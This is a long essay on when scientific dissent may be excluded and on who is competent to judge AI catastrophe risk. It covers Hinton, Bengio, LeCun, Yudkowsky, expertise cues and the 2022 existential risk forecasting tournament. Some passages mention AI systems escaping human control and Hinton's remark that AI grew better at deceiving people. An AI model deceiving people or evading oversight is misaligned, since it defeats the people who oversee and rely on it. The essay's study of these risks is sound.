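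A test that requires all of its conditions gives very different results from one that requires any single condition. Suppose that people judge each condition to fit 10% of legitimate dissent and 80% of harmful dissent, and that their errors on different conditions are independent. A test that requires all of four conditions would condemn one legitimate dissenter in 10,000 but catch only 41% of harmful dissent. A test that requires any one of three would catch 99% of harmful dissent but condemn 27% of legitimate dissenters. Real errors won't be independent, because a reader who dislikes a paper will tend to find that it meets every condition, so the four-condition test would condemn more than one legitimate dissenter in 10,000.

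### Tobacco, climate and stomach ulcers

Any test for excluding dissenters should exclude the tobacco companies, one of which stated in an internal memo that "doubt is our product", without also excluding Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, two Australian doctors who were right when nearly everyone in their field disagreed with them.

In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed ulcers on excess stomach acid, often made worse by stress, and thought bacteria could hardly survive in the stomach. Warren, a pathologist, kept finding curved bacteria in stomach samples, and Marshall, who was still training as a physician, helped him investigate. An Australian gastroenterology society rejected their conference abstract in 1983. The next year they published a study of 100 patients in *The Lancet*, reporting that almost all of those with ulcers had the bacteria. Marshall then drank a culture of the bacteria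 and developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. Later trials showed that antibiotics stopped most ulcers from coming back, and the two men won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

The table applies the three accounts to these cases, along with three simpler tests: bad motives, lack of expertise in the field and opposition to an established consensus.

| Test | Tobacco and climate doubt | Bacterial theory of ulcers |
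|---|---|---|
| Bad motives | Catches tobacco companies, but is hard to prove against climate sceptics | Lets it through |
| Lack of expertise | Catches McIntyre and McKitrick, but misses qualified scientists with tobacco money | Could wrongly exclude it |
| Opposition to a consensus | Catches both once a consensus exists | Wrongly excludes it |
| Biddle and Leuschner | Catches the clearest cases of both | Lets it through |
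| Le Bihan and Amadi | Catches both if the research is skewed | Lets it through if reviewers are fair |
| Miller | Catches both | Could wrongly exclude it |

The consensus test fails most clearly, because the acid theory had been standard for decades and a gastroenterology journal could have refused to print objections to it for the same reason the South African editors gave. Testing for expertise is also risky, because neither man was a gastroenterologist. A sensible editor might have replied that recognising bacteria under a microscope is a pathologist's job, but somebody has to decide which field a question belongs to, and the gastroenterologists would probably have claimed this one.

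Biddle and Leuschner's account does not justify dismissing the ulcer researchers, mainly because of its third and fourth conditions. Marshall and Warren weren't protecting an industry at patients' expense, and the companies that sold acid-reducing drugs had most to lose if the two researchers were right. The second condition is less favorable to them. Marshall's experiment had no control and only one subject, Marshall himself, so a hostile reviewer could easily have said that it violated established standards. An editor who used that condition alone might have rejected it.

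Miller's third condition carries a similar danger, because meeting it alone makes dissent inappropriate. Marshall was convinced well before most gastroenterologists thought the evidence sufficient. If they had set the accepted range, he might have fallen outside it. Le Bihan and Amadi's account would do better if reviewers could tell skewed research from research whose conclusion they found absurd. Marshall's talent for publicity would have satisfied the other half of Le Bihan and Amadi's test.

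The tobacco case shows a different weakness. The companies paid for a lot of competent research into other possible causes of lung cancer, such as heredity and viruses. This research helped them suggest that it was an open question whether smoking caused the disease, but a reviewer who checked each paper would have found no violated standard. Biddle and Leuschner don't claim that their conditions cover this research, since they offer them as sufficient but not necessary. Miller's first condition might cover it, but only if someone could show that the process behind it was politically illegitimate, which would have been difficult before the companies' internal documents came out.

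### Trust as the alternative

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann object to this whole approach in their book *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018). Elliott sets out two of their arguments. The first is that every available criterion, in practice, either lets through some inappropriate dissent or excludes some legitimate dissent. The second is that even with a perfect criterion, people would still not know what to do with the dissent it identified. They see little promise in banning such dissent, arguing against it or discrediting the dissenters.

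The ulcer case supports their first point, and so does research on peer review. In a 1977 experiment, Michael Mahoney found that reviewers were strongly biased against manuscripts whose results contradicted their own position. People who already favour one side will apply any criterion, and they will probably find more violated standards on the other side. Independence is meant to prevent this problem in private judgment, but an editor's mistake also affects everyone who would have read the paper.

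De Melo-Martín and Intemann propose dealing with public distrust instead. They think bad dissent does much less damage when people trust scientific institutions, and they want institutions to earn that trust by tackling the commercialisation of academic research, scientific misconduct and the improper influence of values on science. A smoker in the 1950s who trusted medical researchers more than cigarette companies would have been harder to confuse, and these measures would not have silenced Marshall and Warren.

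Elliott objects that trust takes years to build, while journalists and officials have to decide quickly whose views to report or act on. He also thinks that criteria work well enough in egregious cases but that less clear-cut cases are hard. One of his examples is bisphenol A, where some people see industry-driven denial and others see a reasonable scientific dispute. For such cases, he recommends identifying the value judgments on each side and addressing them openly. That may clarify a dispute, but it will not always settle whether an editor should publish.

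### A model of suppressed evidence

*Does it Harm Science to Suppress Dissenting Evidence?* (Coates 2024) uses a computer simulation in which ten scientists choose between two treatments. Treatment A works 50% of the time and treatment B 51%, but the scientists don't know this and start with weak, random opinions. In a typical version, each scientist tests the treatment they prefer 100 times per round, then updates their opinion based on their own results and whatever the journal publishes.

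Coates compared two journal policies. Under Random, the journal publishes some of the results, chosen by lot. Under Hiding Dissent, it chooses results in the same way but drops any that all the assigned reviewers, who are other scientists in the group, regard as dissenting. For a reviewer who prefers A, a dissenting result is one in which B did better than she expects of A, or A did worse than she expects of B. Coates ran each version 3,000 times, with 2,000 rounds per run.

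Hiding dissent usually made the group less likely to agree on the better treatment, B, but when the group did agree on B, it did so faster. Early bad luck explains why agreement on B became less likely. If two scientists each run 100 tests, one on A and the other on B, A will come out ahead about 42% of the time. A few such results can lead most of the group to prefer A. The reviewers then start blocking evidence for B, and fewer scientists test B themselves, so eventually everyone may prefer A.

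In the basic version, scientists never test the treatment they think is worse. This is unrealistic, so Coates also let each of them try it occasionally. The group then always reached the right answer under Random, but still sometimes failed under Hiding Dissent because reviewers blocked the results of those occasional tests.

Coates then tried three changes that defenders of exclusion might want:

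- When reviewers blocked only the most extreme dissent, the group did as well as under Random only if they blocked very little, and by then it was just as slow.
- When the journal published freely for a long time before it began to hide dissent, the group was right as often as under Random and reached agreement sooner on average.
- When one scientist was a biased agent who tested only A and got inflated results, the group was still more likely to favour B under Random, though it never settled completely. Under Hiding Dissent, it settled for good on either B or A.

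The third change bears most directly on the tobacco companies and, surprisingly, Random generally did better than Hiding Dissent. Under Random, the biased results lead honest scientists to try A, but they return to B after running their own tests. Under Hiding Dissent, the biased results can help A to win early, and reviewers then block the corrections. With three or four biased agents alongside the ten honest scientists, Hiding Dissent did better, but both policies mostly failed, and Coates warns that this may be an artefact of the model. Hiding Dissent could also do better when scientists started with much firmer opinions, partly because under Random the rounds then often ran out before the group agreed.

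These results are evidence against excluding work because reviewers dislike its conclusion, which is what Mahoney's reviewers tended to do. They are weaker evidence against the accounts of harmful dissent, because the simulated reviewers never look at methods. Coates therefore didn't test whether reviewers who could notice an insensitive strain of rat or a discarded pattern would do better. The model also leaves out public trust, and real journals don't choose papers by lot. The evidence is stronger because Hiding Dissent also reached the right consensus less often than several other publication policies, and because other researchers' models of biased reviewing had similar results.

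Coates suggests that the second change may justify the South African editors, though he says the model can't show how much evidence is enough. This is hard to judge from inside a field, as the ulcer case shows. Gastroenterologists had plenty of evidence about acid-reducing drugs, much of it accurate, because the drugs did heal ulcers for a time. They had far less evidence about antibiotics, which few of them had tried. A group in Coates's model can likewise have an accurate opinion of the worse treatment and little information about the better one. Before excluding a dissenter, editors should therefore ask whether anyone has seriously tested the alternative. For AIDS the answer was yes, since antiretroviral drugs attack HIV and patients who took them lived longer.

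### Settled evidence and agreed methods

All these justifications depend on something the field already has. Fantl's layperson needs experts who agree. Biddle and Leuschner's account requires established standards, Miller's requires an accepted range of thresholds, and Le Bihan and Amadi's requires some idea of what unskewed research would look like. Coates's exception requires a long period of open publication in which people have tested both possibilities.

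Standards such as the toxicologists' rule about rats come from checking a method on a known case. The toxicologists knew of substances that reliably act like oestrogen and could use one as a positive control. Before testing a new chemical on a strain of rat, they could check that the strain responded to the control. A strain that doesn't respond is a bad choice whatever you believe about bisphenol A, so people on both sides can accept the rule. Without such a check, saying that a dissenter has violated the standards may only mean that she rejects your standards.

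Agreement on methods can be enough to justify dismissing a dissenter even when the evidence is unsettled. Two research groups may disagree about whether a new drug works but agree that a trial should have a control group, so either can object to an uncontrolled trial without assuming that the drug works or that it doesn't. When people disagree about the methods too, an editor who enforces one side's standards has in effect decided the dispute. Researchers who predict or deny a catastrophe from AI have no positive control, because no such catastrophe has happened that they could test a forecasting method against.

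## Who is competent to judge whether AI could cause a catastrophe?

If you can't test forecasters on past AI catastrophes, you can at least look for people with the right expertise. It is hard to say who they are, because judging whether AI systems will escape human control and do enormous damage requires answering four questions, and different people know about each.

| Question | Who knows most about it |
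|---|---|
| Capability: will AI systems become able to overpower us, and when? | Machine-learning researchers, chip designers, economists who study investment in AI |
| Aims: could training give them aims that conflict with ours? | Researchers who study how trained systems behave in new situations |
| Control: would developers and governments fail to notice and correct this? | Safety engineers, and people who study companies, regulators and international politics |
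| Harm: could the damage reach catastrophe? | Specialists in computer security, infectious disease, weapons, and power and food supplies |

No profession covers all four. An epidemiologist can estimate how fast an engineered virus would spread but is not trained to judge whether an AI system might try to release one. AI safety research, the field that studies how to keep AI systems under human control, comes closest, since its researchers think about how the questions relate to each other. But most of them trained in computer science, mathematics or philosophy, and few have worked for a regulator or in a virology laboratory.

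You can combine the answers by multiplying the four probabilities, as long as each one assumes a yes to the questions before it. Someone who puts every probability at 0.8 should have a credence of 0.41 in catastrophe, and someone who puts every one at 0.4 should have 0.026. They differ by a factor of two on each question but by a factor of 16 on the result, so two researchers can end up far apart even if both gave reasonable answers. The product covers only this route to catastrophe and leaves out others, such as a terrorist using AI to design a weapon, which wouldn't require the system to have aims of its own.

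Expertise on a single question is therefore more useful for ruling out a catastrophe than for predicting one. If a machine-learning researcher could show that sufficiently capable systems had only a 1% chance of arriving this century, the chance of this kind of catastrophe in that time could be no higher, whatever political scientists thought about regulators. Predicting a catastrophe with confidence requires a confident yes to all four questions. But many people who warn about AI claim only that the risk is too high to accept, which doesn't require any of the four probabilities to be close to 1.

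### Judging outside your field

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Nathan Ballantyne (2019) says that experts trespass when they pass judgment in a field where they lack competence. Some trespassers are easy to spot, such as Linus Pauling on vitamin C. Ballantyne thinks trespassing is harder to notice on hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from two or more fields. Explaining what killed the dinosaurs, for instance, involves palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Each specialist has some of the relevant expertise and may not notice what they lack.

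Ballantyne recommends either acquiring the missing expertise, as the philosopher Al Mele did when he learned enough neuroscience to assess scientists' claims about free will, or giving confident answers only to the narrower questions that your own field can settle. You can also make an answer conditional. A machine-learning researcher could say that if companies keep adding computing power at the present rate, AI systems will be able to do a certain kind of work by 2030, without predicting whether governments will allow it.

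He also considers three excuses a trespasser might offer. One is that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute, which he thinks is true of astrology. A machine-learning researcher who regards safety research as armchair speculation is using this excuse, but she needs to know the research well enough to make that judgment. Another is that the trespasser's own evidence is conclusive, but then it is puzzling that informed people are still arguing.

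The most common excuse is probably that skills transfer between fields. In an experiment first run in 1908 and repeated in 1941, boys shot BB guns at a target under water. Some had first heard an explanation of how water bends light, and when the experimenters changed the target's depth, these boys needed fewer shots than the others to hit it. Their knowledge transferred because the same principle applied at both depths. Knowing how a neural network learns may help in the same way with the aims question. It is much less likely to help you predict how a ministry would respond to warning signs.

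Levy and Varley think, in *Mind the guardrails*, that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but that a justified trespasser must also know how, and to whom, to defer. For a researcher who comments on all four questions, this means taking seriously what people in the other fields think.

It isn't always clear who is trespassing on another field. The economics writer Noah Smith, in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, gives the example of William Happer, a physicist who denies that humans are changing the climate. Another philosopher classed Happer as a trespasser, but climate science draws heavily on physics, so his being a physicist doesn't settle whether he is one. AI risk is a much younger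 subject, and its boundaries are even less clear.

If every expert who answers all four questions is trespassing, all of them should be less confident, whether they call catastrophe impossible or certain. But it doesn't follow that the risk is small. Someone unsure enough to put each of the four probabilities at 0.5 has a credence of about 0.06 in catastrophe, which is far too high to ignore.

### What Hinton, Bengio and LeCun believe

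Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on neural networks, the kind of system behind today's AI. LeCun did postdoctoral work in Hinton's group and later worked with Bengio at Bell Labs on a network that read handwritten cheques. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could destroy humanity, but LeCun thinks this is very unlikely.

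In December 2025, Hinton told CNN that he was probably more worried than he had been two years earlier, because AI had improved faster than he expected, particularly at reasoning and deceiving people. In public he usually puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20%, but his independent assessment is above 50%, according to *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Hinton has explained the difference by saying that he takes into account the opinions of other people he knows, who think the risk is lower.

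Hinton's move towards the sceptics is conciliationism in practice, and it makes expert opinions harder to combine. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.01. Averaging that with Hinton's personal assessment of 0.5 gives about 0.26, while averaging it with 0.15, the middle of his public range, gives 0.08. The lower figure counts the sceptics twice, because Hinton had already adjusted his public range towards their views. It is better to ask experts what they would think if they ignored one another's views.

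Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict without goals of its own. That October, he told the *Wall Street Journal* that even a 1% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. In January 2026, he told *Fortune* that the Scientist AI research had made him much more optimistic about a technical solution. His optimism concerns the aims question, not whether companies would adopt such a design, which is part of the control question.

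LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, a company that aims to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves from video and other sensory data. In a January 2026 interview with *MIT Technology Review*, he still rejected large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, as a route to human-level intelligence. But he has long said that machines will eventually surpass people, so doubts about AI's capabilities can't be the only reason he isn't worried.

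When Hinton suggested in August 2025 that AI systems should have something like maternal instincts, LeCun replied that he had been proposing a version of this for years. LeCun wants systems that can pursue only the goals people give them, within built-in guardrails such as submission to humans and empathy. His proposal is an answer to the question of what aims AI systems would have, but nobody has yet built a human-level system to test it on.

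### Goldman's five cues

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice should choose between two experts who disagree, when she can't rely on any opinion of her own about their subject. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use:

- the arguments each expert gives for her own view and against her rival's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the two experts by third parties, including formal credentials
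- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Levy accepts that these cues distinguish reliable experts from unreliable ones and that people already use them. But he doubts that novices can use them to settle a lasting dispute, because if the cues were easy to apply, people would usually have settled it already. The disagreement between Hinton, Bengio and LeCun is a good test of this claim.

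An outsider can seldom check an expert's arguments directly, because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only people in the field can tell whether they are true. He suggests watching how experts handle objections instead, since one who answers every objection probably knows more than one who leaves several unanswered. But Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor guide, and Levy expects well-prepared debaters to look better than genuine experts who lack their skill. In June 2023, Bengio and LeCun, each with a partner, debated in Toronto whether AI poses an existential threat, and the audience vote moved a few percentage points towards LeCun's side, a shift that would lead hardly anyone to change their mind about AI.

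Yudkowsky and Soares think the quality of the arguments is mostly self-evident, and that many sceptics dismiss the worries without much counterargument. But LeCun's guardrail proposal is a counterargument, and judging whether it succeeds takes some technical knowledge.

Agreement doesn't help much either. Two of the three prizewinners, Hinton and Bengio, are worried, but Goldman warns against just counting experts, since a guru's slavish followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. Hinton and Bengio are not followers of anyone, but both expressed their fears publicly in the spring of 2023, after seeing the same new systems, so their judgments may not be fully independent. If the three judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, a two-to-one split gives a credence of 0.60 that the majority is right. If one of the two had merely copied the other, the credence would be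 0.50.

Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman relies on a principle about non-independent opinions that isn't always true. For example, a follower who chooses carefully whom to follow gives you some evidence about the leader. But this would only put the figure between 0.50 and 0.60. Levy's objection is more serious. Scientists constantly rely on one another's work, and it takes expertise in a field to know how much reliance is healthy. So if a sceptic says that safety researchers agree because of groupthink, an outsider can't easily tell whether that's true.

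In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the disagreement is itself a sign of an immature field, because experts in a mature technical field wouldn't disagree this much about a machine. They compare AI to a world in which physicists grow ever larger bombs without understanding how they work. This is a good argument against being reassured by the lack of consensus. But if the field is that immature, there is also less reason to trust anyone's confident forecast, including theirs.

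Credentials don't show which of three people who share a prize is the best judge of whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Hinton also won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, but both prizes were for discoveries, and nobody gives a degree or a prize for judging AI catastrophe well. It is more relevant that governments have trusted Bengio to chair the *International AI Safety Report*, first published in January 2025, which draws on about 100 experts. This suggests that he can represent a range of opinion fairly, though it doesn't show that his own opinion is right. The role also counts in his favour by Levy and Varley's standard, because it requires him to take other fields' evidence seriously.

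Experts' personal interests don't settle whose judgement to trust, because people on both sides have them. LeCun has an AI company to run, Bengio has a safety organisation to fund, and Hinton has staked his reputation on his warnings.

So far this supports Levy, who concludes that philosophers should abandon the novice's problem. He thinks we use the cues to extend trust that we already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust the professors they employ, and someone who trusts a fringe institute will trust the people it honours. Checking credentials more carefully won't help the second person. Levy would rather change people's surroundings, for instance by helping reliable news sources reach more people.

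His argument is persuasive if the cues have to settle who is right, but less so if they only have to shift your credence a little, which is often all a person in doubt can hope for. He also allows that outsiders can sometimes check a track record, even in an esoteric field. Someone who doesn't understand how ChatGPT works can still notice when it has stopped working. Track records are the most useful cue in the AI dispute because several of the experts' forecasts were about what systems like ChatGPT would be able to do.

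### Does building AI teach you what it will do?

In another of Levy's examples, new brake pads that work well are evidence that your mechanic can fit them, but not that you needed them. Similarly, the success of neural networks shows that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun knew how to build them, but it is much weaker evidence that they can predict what AI will do to the world.

*Against Conflating Expertise*, a forum post, argues that a master printing-press mechanic in Gutenberg's time would not have been the best person to predict the effects of the press. It suggests that the historian Yuval Noah Harari may be better prepared than LeCun to explore the effects of AI. When a commenter asked for other inventions whose consequences outsiders had predicted better than the inventors, the reply cited the internet and nuclear weapons, and credited the novelist Wilkie Collins with anticipating the idea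 of mutually assured destruction.

That is weak evidence, because many novelists have imagined future weapons and some were bound to be right. Nuclear scientists also predicted fairly well. In June 1945, a committee of Manhattan Project scientists led by James Franck warned that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would lead to a nuclear arms race.

The history of AI provides a better example. In 1965, Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. That same year, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that researchers' methods would soon stall. Dreyfus lost to a chess program two years later, but he was much closer to the truth than Simon.

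The distinction between building AI and understanding its effects matters most for questions about control and harm. Questions about capability and aims often require technical knowledge. According to a comment under *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a 2023 forum post, Hinton became concerned about superintelligence while working on a learning method that resembled the brain's. He realised that backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, would be better than any brain-inspired method. Making that observation took technical knowledge that Harari does not have.

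The post concludes that the three prizewinners' opinions on AI risk deserve more weight than most people's, but that no individual deserves as much weight on this subject as an expert would in most others. That seems about right. The three were right to persist with neural networks from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s, when the field made little progress. But the post argues that they were right partly for the wrong reason, because they wanted to imitate the brain, and neural networks probably work well for other reasons. (A commenter replied that the brain may work well for those same reasons.) They also didn't foresee how fast AI would improve in the few years before 2023.

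If builders aren't experts in the consequences, people who study AI risk full time might be, but most of them choose that work because they are already worried. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 young researchers think AI is very dangerous, and that half of them go into safety research, compared with 2% of the other 900. Whether or not the worried researchers are right, the field then has 68 members, and 50 of them, or 74%, think AI is very dangerous.

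AI companies have the opposite problem, since people who expect a catastrophe may refuse to work for them. This selection makes the number of worried people in each group less informative but doesn't affect the quality of their arguments. Safety specialists also lack a long record, because their field is only about 25 years old and had no highly capable systems to study for most of that time.

### Forecasts by LeCun and Hinton

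LeCun has made clearer predictions than most of his colleagues, and some of them have come due.

| Date | Forecast | Result by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s onwards | Neural networks will work well if researchers persist with them | Right |
| 2016 | Machines will learn mostly from unlabelled data, and only a little from rewards | Mostly right, though learning from rewards has become more important |
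| January 2022 | No system trained only on text will learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table | Wrong, at least for questions put in words |
| 2023 | Errors will build up in long answers, and only a different design can fix this | Mostly wrong so far |
| 2023 | Within about five years, nobody in their right mind will use this kind of language model | Not due until 2028 |

An outsider can check LeCun's forecast about the table by asking a chatbot the question. Chatbots were answering it correctly by 2023. LeCun can reply that he meant an understanding of the physical world, and that a correct answer doesn't show that a system could clear the table. But he had claimed that no text contained the information, and the chatbots evidently learned it from some source.

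LeCun supported his forecast about errors with a formula. If each word has a probability *e* of going wrong, and nothing can undo an error, an answer of *n* words will be correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* at 0.01, a 500-word answer would be correct less than 1% of the time. The arithmetic is right, but language models can notice and fix their mistakes. By 2026, they were completing programming tasks that take skilled people hours.

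Hinton's best-known mistake was to overestimate AI's effect on radiology. In 2016, he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because neural networks would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists and want more of them. In 2025, Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, so part of his mistake was about how hospitals work, which is closer to the question of whether people can control AI than to the question of what AI will be able to do.

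But Hinton has also underestimated AI. He said in 2023 that he used to think systems smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Bengio shortened his estimate around the same time. Bengio has made fewer memorable forecasts than the other two, so his record may look better only because there is less of it to check.

### Yudkowsky's early forecasts

Yudkowsky has no university degree, but he did more than almost anyone to develop the argument that AI could kill everyone. He thinks it almost certainly will if companies go on as they are. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, argued that people should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to anyone else who is smart and has spent a long time thinking about AI risk.

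Garfinkel's clearest examples are old. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that powerful nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010 and argued that it would probably wipe out humanity unless superintelligent AI came first. In 2001, he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

Another example comes from a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement, without much computing power, building a system that could rewrite its own code and would soon transform the world. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and data, and both have since proved central to progress in AI. Yudkowsky may still be right that progress will be sudden once AI can improve itself without human help.

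Critics of the post replied that Yudkowsky had long ago disowned his early writings, and that he had called the 2001 date "only a guess". A disowned forecast is still part of your record, but you are less likely to repeat a mistake if you have learned from it. Garfinkel said he couldn't find any explanation from Yudkowsky of what the nanotechnology forecast had taught him about predicting danger from AI.

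Garfinkel had called his examples cherry-picked and put the chance that he would want to correct something at around 50%. He later corrected several things. He wrote that he hadn't done enough to defend his main claim about deference, that he should have explained how he chose the examples, and that he might drop one about what theorems of rational choice imply for AI. He stood by the nanotechnology example because it closely resembles what Yudkowsky now predicts about AI. He still thought Yudkowsky's record suggested a substantial bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions.

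A cherry-picked list is weak evidence about how often someone is right. Suppose a person makes 50 forecasts, each with an 80% chance of being right. There is a 95% chance that at least six will fail, so a critic could nearly always find six to list. A critic could also list six failures by someone who is right only 60% of the time, so you couldn't tell the two forecasters apart from the lists. The table of LeCun's forecasts has a similar weakness, because people are most likely to remember his boldest claims.

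Garfinkel originally meant to make the stronger claim that a dramatic and apparently overconfident belief had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage of his career. Few people have more than a handful of such guiding beliefs, so several failures among them would be much better evidence than six failures out of 50. Garfinkel dropped the claim because he wasn't sure he could defend it.

One critic objected that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that other people's records look better mainly because they never made big claims. The critic thought people should correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still take his ideas very seriously. Garfinkel answered that someone can be an innovative thinker without their credences deserving unusual weight.

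Both points seem right, and which one matters more depends on what you want from an expert. If you want arguments to examine, originality matters. If you have to divide money between preventing AI catastrophe and preventing pandemics, the exact credence can matter a great deal. Saving humanity from a pandemic loses 99% of its long-term value if AI has a 99% chance of killing everyone anyway, but only 5% if the chance is 5%.

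### Narrow and broad rankings

If you judge competence broadly, the three prizewinners rank equally and Yudkowsky ranks far below them. The ranking changes when you judge them narrowly, one question at a time.

| | Broad judgment | Capability | Aims | Control and harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Very high | Right about neural networks, too early on radiology | Technical knowledge, no tested forecasts | No tested record |
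| Bengio | Very high | Right about neural networks, few dated forecasts | Technical knowledge and current research | No tested record, but works with other fields |
| LeCun | Very high | Right about neural networks, wrong about what text could teach | Technical knowledge and an untested design | No tested record |
| Yudkowsky | Low on credentials | Much too early in 2001, underrated computing power | Original arguments and long study | No tested record |

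LeCun's judgment of what language models can do should count for less than Hinton's or Bengio's, because he has repeatedly underestimated the models. It shouldn't count for much less, since the evidence is only a few forecasts. His mistakes are also weak evidence about whether the guardrails he proposes would work, since a system can be more capable than he expected without being dangerous.

Yudkowsky's standing, at least as a source of arguments, improves most when expertise is judged narrowly, on the question of AI's aims. His record gives less reason to adopt his near-certainty. Bengio is probably the best placed of the prizewinners to judge that question because he is working on it now, though he could be too hopeful about his own design.

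None of the four has a tested record on the control and harm questions, so their fame in AI should count for little there. An official who wants to know whether a government would act on warning signs in time could learn more from a career aviation or nuclear regulator.

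## Do specialists or good general forecasters judge AI risk better?

An official could ask about catastrophic AI risk from superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments on many subjects, instead of AI researchers or regulators. Judging expertise broadly, by accuracy on other subjects, favours superforecasters, while judging it narrowly, by knowledge of the subject, favours AI specialists. But specialists have no tested record on AI catastrophes, and superforecasters earned their records mainly on political and economic questions whose answers were known within about two years.

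### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats. Participants made individual forecasts, discussed them in teams, revised them and wrote down their reasons. The Institute offered prizes for reasons that helped others forecast well.

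Because forecasters can't be paid in 2100 for having been right in 2022, the Institute used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and scored higher the closer they came. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives these median forecasts.

| AI causes this by the given year | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
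|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| More than 10% of humans die within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans are left, by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans are left, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The specialists' estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times as high as the superforecasters' estimate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the two groups differed most on AI, in percentage points, and least on nuclear war. They made all these forecasts by October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

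Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion left both sides' views roughly unchanged. They suspect that people look for evidence to confirm their views when nobody will check their forecasts soon. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were.

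The long-run forecasts have an innocent explanation. Someone who expects dangerous systems to arrive around 2045 should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Overestimating how much other people worry is a mistake, but someone who makes it can still be right about AI. The superforecasters didn't change their forecasts much either, so if the explanation is right, it probably applies to them too.

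Participants who were good at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of risk. The best fifth of the AI specialists on this skill put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, below the superforecasters' median, but that group had only five people. Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored higher on this skill because they predicted one another's answers better. They are a small group who often discuss forecasts together, so their higher scores may have little to do with judging risk.

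The specialists were not a random sample of AI researchers, and only about 30 of them answered the AI questions. Commenters under the Institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. They also pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a serious danger, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

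The commenters also discussed a separate survey of the public, in which asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An Institute employee replied that the effect was probably smaller among tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject. That seems likely, but even a tenfold reduction would exceed the gap between the two groups.

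### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both did much better than educated members of the public.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

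| Result | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The specialists gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four results depend largely on how fast language models improved, so it is better to count them as one result, which favours the specialists' view of AI progress by between 2 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but only independent results can be combined that way. Someone who started out undecided between the groups should now be 70 to 80% confident that the specialists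 understood AI progress better.

The questions about climate technology are a reason for some caution, because experts did worse on them than superforecasters. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, experts by more. Experts may simply expect more progress than superforecasters do, which would make them more accurate only when a technology advances quickly.

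The Institute found that the correlations between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If accurate forecasters had given consistently higher or lower estimates, that would have been a reason to trust their estimates.

This rules out a strong relationship but not a modest one. With 169 people, the margin of error on a correlation is about 0.15 in either direction. Luck also affects scores on 38 questions, and if it accounted for half the variation, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.2.

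### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

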